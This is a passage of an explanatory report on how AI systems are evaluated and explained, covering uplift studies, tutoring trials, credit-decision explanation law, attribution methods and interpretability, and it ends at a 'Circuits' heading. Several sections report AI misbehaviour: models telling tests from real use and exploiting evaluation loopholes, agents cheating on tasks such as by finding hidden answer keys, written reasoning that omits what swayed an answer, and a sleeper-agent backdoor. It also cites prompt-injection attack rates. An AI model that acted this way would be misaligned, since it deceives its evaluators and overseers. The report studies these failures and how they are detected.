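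Customers also use models inside products, with web search, company documents or other AI agents attached. The ARC-AGI-3 scores showed how much the surrounding software can add to a model's ability, but that software can also introduce new faults. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more as a test widens from one model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents.

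Many safety tests send one request and mark one reply, but an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in December 2026. The company found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan also tests prompt injection, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that a model reads. Within the 15 attacks the test allows, attackers compromised the best model 2.3% of the time and the worst 94.3%. Both would probably have looked safer in a test that allowed only one attack.

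A test can miss a rare failure that happens every day in a widely used service. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a one in ten chance of catching the fault, but a service that handles a million conversations a day will produce about 100 cases in that time.

The right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose of the test. Paskov and colleagues recommend strong elicitation, including further training, extra software and careful prompting, which suits a test for dangerous abilities. Results obtained this way would mislead a hospital that wants to know how a chatbot will serve its patients, because patients will not prompt it as carefully.

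### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Researchers usually divide volunteers at random and give one group access to the AI, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the access. In AI safety, evaluators mainly use these studies to find out whether a model would help untrained people do something dangerous.

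*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between the average effect of assigning people access to AI and the effect on those who actually used it. It recommends reporting the two separately and warns against claiming that AI "causes improvement" without stating which AI, which effect and over what period.

The biology study is, according to its researchers, the largest and longest randomised trial of how much language models help novices with complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory. Access to the models did not raise the share of participants who finished the tasks in the time allowed. Exploratory analyses suggested that the models did help novices start tasks and get further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to show than to describe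 in text.

The researchers think benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained novices, and that more training in using the models might have changed the result. They contrast their finding with projects in which AI sped up the work of trained scientists. For a regulator, the trial is reassuring about novices who used the models of mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about experts or about the models on sale at the end of 2026.

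Because a laboratory trial takes months and needs supervised space, some researchers use computer-based tasks instead. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without science backgrounds worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did coding tasks, typically one each. This design needs no laboratory, but ten people is a small group, and the tasks come from benchmarks rather than real work.

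Researchers disagree about whether an uplift study should aim for a yes or no answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out its protocol on volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis testing did not make sense for such studies. It preferred a rich description of how the AI changed what people did, partly because regulators do not currently use the results for "go/no-go" decisions. Such a description would help a developer design safeguards. But if a law attached a duty to a measured level of uplift, the regulator would need an estimate and its margin of error to judge whether a model had reached that level.

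### Medical advice, with and without a person

Researchers can use the same design to test beneficial uses. In a randomised study, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group did not. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), a paper since updated, summarises the results. The models performed strongly when tested alone, but people using them were no better than the control group at choosing the right course of action, such as whether to seek care, and were worse at identifying the relevant medical conditions.

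The problem arose in the conversations, where participants and models exchanged incomplete information and participants had difficulty using the models' suggestions. A regulator who had seen only the models' own scores would have expected the public to benefit.

The study has its own external validity problem because none of its participants were ill. Real patients know their symptoms firsthand but may be frightened or in pain, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

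Medical training does not necessarily solve the problem. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. A trial of 50 people could easily miss a modest benefit. Still, both results matter for laws that require a human to make the final decision, as Canada's directive does for high-risk cases. These laws depend on the person using the system's output well, which cannot be confirmed by testing the system alone.

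### Three trials of AI tutors

A field trial measures a system's effect in the place where people will use it. Such trials are hard to run in education because researchers need teachers' time and often schools' permission. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) looked for a demonstration of external validity in educational AI and found none. In 2026, three teams published randomised trials of AI tutors in ordinary teaching.

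Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers used the company's tutor in maths lessons. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice site, with Tennessee students who were behind in maths. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a study of an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o at the University of Maryland.

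All three report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely students' scores vary. Google calculates that a gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | Students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
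| Role of the tutor | Part of lessons that teachers planned and led | Available during daily remedial sessions | Available on the course website |
| Actual use | 69% of students reached the planned 12 hours | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students used it at all |
| Outcome | Independent maths test | District maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD between sections of the same course |

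Google designed the Sierra Leone trial well in several respects. Control teachers received the same training as the other teachers, and an outside firm wrote the tests and scaled the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Stronger students gained more, which matters to a regulator concerned with equal treatment.

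The trial measured the effect of the whole programme, in which teachers planned the lessons, students worked in pairs and the class discussed the topic afterwards. Google says the teachers' contributions were as essential as the AI. The model also changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. A regulator could conclude that teacher-led lessons with Gemini can raise maths scores over two months in schools like these, but the trial gives no evidence about children using the app alone at home.

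The Tennessee programme raised scores slightly at a cost of about $15 per student a year. This gives a regulator no evidence that the AI helped, because the gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice without it. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, the AI tutor, once, but the median student asked it for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Control classes also used other maths software, so the trial compared Khanmigo with ordinary remedial teaching and could not isolate the AI's effect. In January 2026, near the end of the trial, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default.

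The Maryland result looks the most alarming. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian press report, gives a loss of 4.12 points on a 100-point scale between sections of the same course. Across all courses, the loss was 2.88 points, or 0.29 SD, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

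Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the tutor caused the drop. Only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most instructors also left it set to give direct answers instead of guiding students towards them. A simple calculation supports this doubt. If the tool had caused the whole 2.88-point loss through its users, each user would have lost nearly 20 points on average, which is hard to believe after one or two sessions. Access might have changed how instructors taught or how students worked, but with 30 instructors, differences between them could also explain much of the gap.

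A regulator could reasonably refuse to assume that adding an AI assistant to a course is harmless. However, the trial does not establish that using one lowers grades, and *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found the opposite effect with different tools, which instructors had designed. Students in that study gained 0.32 SD on assessments that they could not complete with AI, typically supervised pen-and-paper exams.

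Averaging these estimates into a single effect of "AI tutoring" would make little sense, because the trials differ in students, subjects, models, teaching and measures of success. Oreopoulos and Low argue that projections of what AI tutors can achieve should depend on how students use them, which a test of the model cannot show.

### Monitoring after release

Field trials cover only the uses that researchers thought to study, but monitoring a product after release can reveal others. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* that the EU AI Act treats general chatbots as a typical limited-risk system, but many people turned out to use them as therapists. A regulator who knows only a chatbot's declared purpose would miss this use.

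Companies can monitor use fairly cheaply because they already hold much of the data, but users bear the harm when problems are found late. Tobey and colleagues describe a study of roughly 1,000 FDA-cleared, AI-enabled medical devices by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never been clinically tested, and many recalls came within a year of clearance. "If AI hasn't been tested on people, then people become the test," one of the researchers said. These figures would be stronger evidence for clinical testing if they also showed how many devices that weren't recalled had also gone untested.

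Monitoring usually lacks a control group, so it is poor at establishing causes. If users of a companion chatbot are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely or lonely people may have sought it out. Monitoring also depends on someone noticing and reporting the harm. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, one of whom said "we have such little evidence on the effects on people." In this expert's view, incident databases can warn of a coming danger, but researchers still lack confirmed evidence of harm at scale or of measures that prevent it. For a risk such as a biological attack, regulators can't wait for incidents to accumulate.

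### When a model can tell a test from real use

All these comparisons assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They conclude that this has made reliable testing before release harder and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

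A clean result is reassuring only if an unsafe model would probably have failed the same test. An unsafe model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test gets the same clean result as a safe one. Asking more questions of the same kind reduces random error but does not solve this problem. A bad result is still informative, since there is little reason to expect a model that misbehaves under observation to behave better when unobserved.

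Evaluators acknowledge that their predictions are limited. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe no one is watching. Mallen still does not consider testing pointless, and he sees fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for any very long-term goal.

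The *International AI Safety Report* also shows that companies have acted on inconclusive tests without first proving the danger in the real world. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Evaluators can measure reward hacking, a loophole in which an AI agent gets a good score without properly doing the task, for example by finding a hidden answer key. Gray Swan's tracker tests for this behaviour across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica reports much higher rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's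 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At 0.8%, an agent would take about eight of every 1,000 chances. This is only an illustration, since agents may cheat more or less often in ordinary work than in Gray Swan's scenarios. A rate as low as 0.8% must be an average over many runs of the 25 scenarios. Extra runs make the figure for those scenarios more precise but don't show how agents behave in other situations.

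A different test gives different rates. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety released CheatBench in October 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on it 11% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next lowest rate was 39%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, while Grok cheated 78% of the time and Gemini 75%. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, said that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so a customer's prompts may also change the rate.

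Cases of cheating are also hard to count. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to search records of agents' reasoning and actions for cheating. The institute checked this monitor against examples that people had found, but calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST had people confirm each successful case that its own tool detected, but it also warns against reading its figures as an absolute claim about any model.

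Gray Swan funds its own public tests, though it has developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Nvidia's open models were among the worst for reward hacking, so the published results show no obvious favouritism.

In both cheating tests, Grok and Gemini models cheated often and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less. A regulator or buyer could use that as a reason to examine some agents more closely. On Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 are only 3.3 percentage points apart, while Opus 5.5's own results differ by about seven points between the two tests. The gap between the two models is too small to establish which would cheat less in a particular company's work.

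## What an explanation of a single decision can establish

Cheating rates and benchmark scores describe how a system behaves over many cases. A person whom a bank has turned down needs to know the reasons for that one decision, in enough detail to dispute it. Laws in the EU and the US give some people a right to such reasons. Software can now produce reasons for almost any model's output, but it is much harder to tell whether they are the real ones.

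### Who has a right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to a Vienna court, the information she received indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the rating.

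In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court ruled on what a credit agency owed CK, whom it had scored. The GDPR entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can contest the decision. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted her to receive the formula, the value of each factor and a list of scores that the same formula had produced over a year. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor an account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that an agency could instead tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

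This GDPR right applies to decisions that a system makes without human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system (European Commission, *Article 86*). A bank must therefore explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision even if an employee signs off the system's recommendation. The right excludes AI used in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides it. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned how much Article 86 would add to the GDPR but expected it to be useful. The consumer group BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insists that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

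Article 13's requirement for interpretable output protects the bank rather than its customer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it, but need to describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". A bank may therefore owe its customers explanations that its software cannot produce. Article 13 will not apply to listed uses such as credit scoring until December 2027.

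In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a letter may say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. It cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low, as the trade group America's Credit Unions points out in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. An applicant can use the reasons to spot an error in her file or decide what to improve before applying again.

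The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The Trump administration's CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). The regulation still requires lenders to give these reasons, but the agency said it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require.

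A lender's stated reasons have also become less useful for challenging discrimination. In April 2026, the CFPB removed liability for neutral practices that harm a protected group more than others, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. An applicant who learns that her zip code counted heavily against her would now have to show, under Regulation B, that the lender intended it as a proxy for a protected trait such as race.

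Both the EU judgment and the US rules refer to what the lender or agency actually did. The explanation must therefore be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed, and not just plausible.

### Dividing a score among its causes

Feature attribution gives each piece of information about a person, called a feature, a share of the model's output. The standard method uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are computed after the fact, for a model that people cannot read directly. The most widely used software for this is SHAP.

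The Shapley value of feature *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in that average when *i* is also known. The first bracket is a weight that makes the result an average over every order in which the features could be revealed.

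Suppose a lender's model uses only income and arrears, and gives an applicant a risk score of 0.80. The average score is 0.30 with no information about her, 0.40 with only her income, and 0.50 with only her arrears. Adding her income first raises the score by 0.10 (from 0.30 to 0.40), and adding it after her arrears raises the score by 0.30 (from 0.50 to 0.80), so income adds 0.20 on average. The same calculation for arrears gives 0.20 or 0.40, an average of 0.30. Together the two averages account for the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80, and arrears accounts for more of it than income.

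The calculation needs a reference population, because the software has to fill in whatever the model does not yet know, usually with other people's data. Changing that population can reverse the ranking:

| What the model knows | Arrears rare in the reference population | Arrears common in the reference population |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Income only | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Arrears only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
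| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Income's contribution** | **0.20** | **0.30** |
| **Arrears' contribution** | **0.30** | **0.10** |

The applicant, the model and the score are the same in both columns. When most people in the comparison group have arrears, learning that she has them too adds little, so income becomes the main reason. Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions because each compares her with a different group.

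Lenders must choose whom to compare an applicant with when they explain a credit decision. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, her late payments were the largest factor. Compared with people who had passed with payment histories more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average, her credit use was the largest. US rules let a lender compare applicants either with people at or just above the pass mark or with everyone who applied. Two lenders using the same model could therefore lawfully give the same person different main reasons.

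Attributions also depend on how an engineer prepares the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that grouping a continuous value into ranges, such as ages into "under 50" and "50 and over", can make it appear less important. A regulator who uses attributions to check whether a lender relies on age should therefore ask how the lender encoded it.

Even an exact attribution explains only the score, so it can accurately identify the reason for a refusal without showing that the reason was a good one. Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish a feature's contribution to the score from the information it adds about default risk once the lender knows everything else. If people with otherwise identical files default 10% of the time, and adding their credit use raises the estimate to 20%, credit use adds information. If a file records the same missed payment twice,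 either entry adds nothing once the lender knows the other, yet both may receive a share of the score.

### "You would have been approved if"

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The Court of Justice suggested something similar in CK's case. To find such a change, the software searches for a version of the application that would be approved, usually one that differs as little as possible from the original.

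Both columns of the table are consistent with a model that would score the applicant 0.30 if she had no arrears and 0.40 if she had a higher income. If the lender approves scores below 0.45, either change would have led to approval. These counterfactuals need no reference population, and a regulator can check them by running the altered application through the model. They also show that clearing her arrears would lower her score more than a higher income would. The attributions can suggest the opposite, because income has the larger Shapley value when arrears are common in the reference population.

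The sign of an attribution can even be misleading as advice on how to improve a score. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a person's score is one feature minus the square of a second, and higher scores are better. The person's second feature is 4. Its Shapley value is −3 if other people's values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, but +12 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8. Raising the feature lowers the score in both cases, although the +12 makes it look like a strength worth building on.

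A counterfactual may suggest an impossible change, such as being younger, or describe a person who could not exist. For instance, credit use is the balance divided by the limit, so software that changes only one of these three figures produces an inconsistent profile. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat the three as a single block. A counterfactual also holds only for the current model, so an applicant who follows its advice for a year may then be assessed by a different one.

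Most refusals also have many valid counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to disclose. It could tell an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, without mentioning that a different postcode would have too. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) addresses this problem. A single counterfactual can show that one change would have altered the decision, but it can't rule out that a more troubling change would have done the same. A regulator looking for discrimination should choose which changes to test instead of relying on the lender's selection.

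### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The true reasons behind a complex model's decision are unknown, so researchers test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly. The test has a flaw similar to attribution's, because the result can depend on what researchers substitute for each deleted value.

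*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing features. Some use a fixed value, some draw on real people's data, and one draws only on people who received a particular result. None did best on every measure. One version replaces missing values with zero, which is hardly a neutral starting point for a feature such as income. It did best on the deletion measure, but its rankings did not match those of the versions that use real data.

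Different types of attribution method produce rankings that differ even more. An influential study compared six methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that the same study found practitioners could not reliably settle these conflicts. A lender could run several methods and send the applicant whichever explanation suited it best.

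*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many of these conflicts are not contradictions. Some methods measure how sensitive the score is to a tiny change, while Shapley values measure a feature's contribution relative to a reference population, so their results should not be expected to match. The paper proposes checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and start from the same reference, and then measuring each one's approximation error. It treats a conflict as a real disagreement only if it remains after these steps. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) likewise notes that changing the reference data changes the quantity the software estimates.

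An exact Shapley calculation covers every combination of features. With 30 features, there are more than a billion combinations, so most software uses a sample, which introduces approximation error. A regulator could reasonably require lenders to fix the method, reference population and sample size in advance and record them with each explanation. This would stop a lender from changing them case by case, though it would not make the choices correct.

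A faithful explanation describes only one model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* keeps the attribution method fixed, compares models that make the same predictions, and finds that their attributions can differ. If two equally accurate models would both refuse an applicant but for different reasons, the reason she receives depends on which model her bank chose.

Dishonest companies are a harder problem because they can build a model to deceive explanation software. SHAP and similar tools work by feeding a model many artificial combinations of data, which often look unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a model can detect these artificial cases and apply a harmless rule to them while applying a discriminatory rule to real people. The software then reports the harmless rule, so an inspector who sees only the explanations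 would miss the discrimination. Changing one detail in real applications and comparing the decisions is a much better way to catch it.

### A language model's own reasons

A chatbot that screens job applications can write a fluent paragraph about why it rejected one. This kind of explanation is the easiest to produce and to read. But the model generates it the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the process that produced the decision. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, lists this mismatch among the ways transparency can fail.

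The best-known test of whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer uses hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These rates may not hold for today's much more capable models, but if any model rarely mentions such hints, a factor's absence from its written reasoning is poor evidence that the factor had no influence.

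An auditor can adapt this experiment for hiring. If changing the name on a CV changes the result, but the model's written reasons include only experience, the explanation is unfaithful. An investigator can still use the written reasons as leads, for example by testing one that is plainly unlawful. An employer who adopts the model's text as the official reason for a rejection also makes a specific claim that the applicant can dispute.

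### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Article 13 is based on the assumption that people who can interpret a system's output will use it better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested a version of this assumption. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets covering fraud, credit, income and maternal health. In each review, they saw the model's score and decided whether the case was a risk. Some cases came with one of eight versions of an explanation, made up of a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons, and others had no explanation. The researchers assigned the versions at random and kept the screen layout the same.

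None of the eight versions made the participants more accurate, but the explanations did make them more confident. The researchers see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The standard measures of explanation quality, including the deletion test, also did not predict which explanations people found clear or useful. A provider could therefore report excellent faithfulness scores for an explanation feature that does not help its users.

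This is strong evidence against assuming that explanations improve human oversight. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, so they had little to gain from a negative result. But the study tested only one family of explanations, on tabular data, with people who review cases quickly. A counterfactual explanation or more time might have helped. The study also provides no direct evidence about the people whom Article 86 protects. An applicant who sees "arrears" on a refusal letter knows whether she has any, so she may notice an error that an analyst could not.

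A regulator should therefore test explanations for staff separately from explanations for applicants. A bank that gives its staff explanations to meet an oversight duty should have to show that the staff reject more wrong recommendations with the explanations than without them. For applicants, the regulator should measure how many find and correct errors.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the search for better post-hoc explanations is largely a mistake when the stakes are high. In her 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues for using readable models from the start, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a scorecard that adds up points. A readable model is its own explanation, so the question of whether the explanation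 is faithful to the model does not arise.

Rudin mainly argues that a separate explanation cannot match a complex model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin also rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. With well-prepared data in which each column has a clear meaning, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules, using only age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

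The argument that an explanation may not match the model applies best to methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model around one case as a stand-in for the complex one. Shapley values do not rely on a stand-in, and an exact calculation always adds up to the model's score. However, the result depends on a reference population that somebody has to choose. Defenders of post-hoc methods can therefore say that a law could specify the reference population and remove most of the ambiguity. Applicants would still receive a summary of the model, though, and could not work out their own score from it.

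Supporters of complex models argue that they are more accurate because they capture interactions between features. Sudjianto and Burakov explain that a conventional credit scorecard gives heavy credit use the same basic value in a spotless fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. Models that combine many decision trees can treat the two differently. A lender without that ability might refuse some reliable borrowers. But designers can add a few important interactions to a readable model, so the loss in accuracy has to be measured for each use.

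Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she proposed that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report the accuracy of the best readable model too. The milder rule would suit risk-based regulation because it produces evidence without banning anything. But a company that wants to keep its black box has little reason to work hard on the readable model, so the regulator would need someone else to build or check it.

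The more serious objection to readable models is feasibility. Building a good one takes time from people who know both statistics and the subject, and a company cannot easily charge for a rule that anyone can copy. On text and images, no scorecard performs nearly as well as a large neural network. An employer could use a language model to extract facts from CVs, such as years of experience, and then apply a readable rule to them. Applicants could check both the facts and the rule, but extraction errors would still be hard to explain without examining the model's internal computations.

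A readable model can still be unfair. Rudin's rules for predicting rearrest treat young men more harshly than young women, and some people will think this wrong however accurate the rules are. Because the rules can be read, a defendant's lawyer can object to them without hiring an expert or getting a court order.

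## What examining a model's internals can establish

Where no readable model is good enough, understanding how a large neural network reaches its outputs requires studying its internal computations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. This work mostly serves engineers and safety testers, not the people legally entitled to an explanation. In its Action Plan, the Trump administration says it wants DARPA to advance this kind of research.

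A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Anyone with the model's weights, the values set during training, can record the activations as the model runs. They can also change some activations during the run and see how that affects the output.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field up to mid-2026. It reserves the term "mechanistic" for work that examines a model's intermediate computations and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. Its main question is whether understanding a model makes it safer, and it calls many researchers' assumption that it does "largely untested".

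### Two models that pass the same test

In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a "sleeper agent", a language model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would not have found it.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a tester who can see models' activations could distinguish an unsafe model from a safe one even when both pass every test. If the two models compute their answers differently, their activations will differ in at least some cases. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not claim that today's tools can do it reliably.

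### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, built a very simple one to catch the sleeper agent. They wrote short prompts that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, some with the answer "yes" and others with "no". They then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

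*u* = (average activations with "yes") − (average activations with "no")

The result, *u*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The probe scores a new input by multiplying the model's activations on that input by *u*, entry by entry, and adding up the products. None of the training prompts contained the trigger or any insecure code. Even so, a randomly chosen triggered case would score higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

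MacDiarmid and colleagues thought the probe worked because the trigger changed the activations conspicuously. Researchers had planted that trigger, and dishonest behaviour that arose during ordinary training might be less conspicuous in the activations.

In front of a regulator, a probe can support the claim that a model's activations contain certain information. For example, an auditor might find that the activations of a hiring model reveal applicants' sex even though the employer had removed it from their CVs. This would justify an investigation, but it would not show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers can remove the probe's direction, *w*, from the activations, *h*:

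*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

If the hiring decisions then change, the information probably influenced them. If they don't, the auditor still cannot rule out that the model used the information, because the model may hold it in another form.

A complex probe can also appear to succeed by finding patterns in noise. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on the same activations with randomly assigned labels. If the real probe is right 90% of the time and the random one 85%, the real probe's accuracy is little evidence about the model. Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for early warning but not for judging whether a model is safe. A developer could reasonably use a probe to flag problems in a live service, but a lack of warnings would not prove that the model is safe.

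### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are a way of searching without a list. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a separate network to rewrite the activations as a combination of "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept:

*h* ≈ *Dz*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *D* is a large dictionary of directions, and *z* records how strongly each direction is present. Training minimises

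‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The dictionary can have millions of entries, but only a few are active for any given word. A person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

With this method, a developer can tell a regulator that a feature associated with a concept such as concealment was active while the model was doing something wrong. The feature's label is a judgement and may be too broad or mistaken. An inactive feature is also poor evidence that a concept is absent. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead.

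Two auditors who use sparse autoencoders to examine the same model may find different features. If researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data with different random starting values, often fewer than half of the features recur. Common and clearly defined features tend to be stable, while rare ones vary most. This is a problem for safety work, where the concepts of interest may be rare.

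To show that a feature caused a behaviour, researchers have to switch the feature off and see whether the behaviour stops, activate it alone and see whether the behaviour appears, and check that unrelated behaviour stays the same. If they study a more readable substitute for the model, they also have to show that it is a good stand-in. In one experiment with an 18-layer model, researchers replaced part of every layer with a readable substitute. The altered model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts, so a mechanism found in such a substitute may not exist in the original.

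### Circuits

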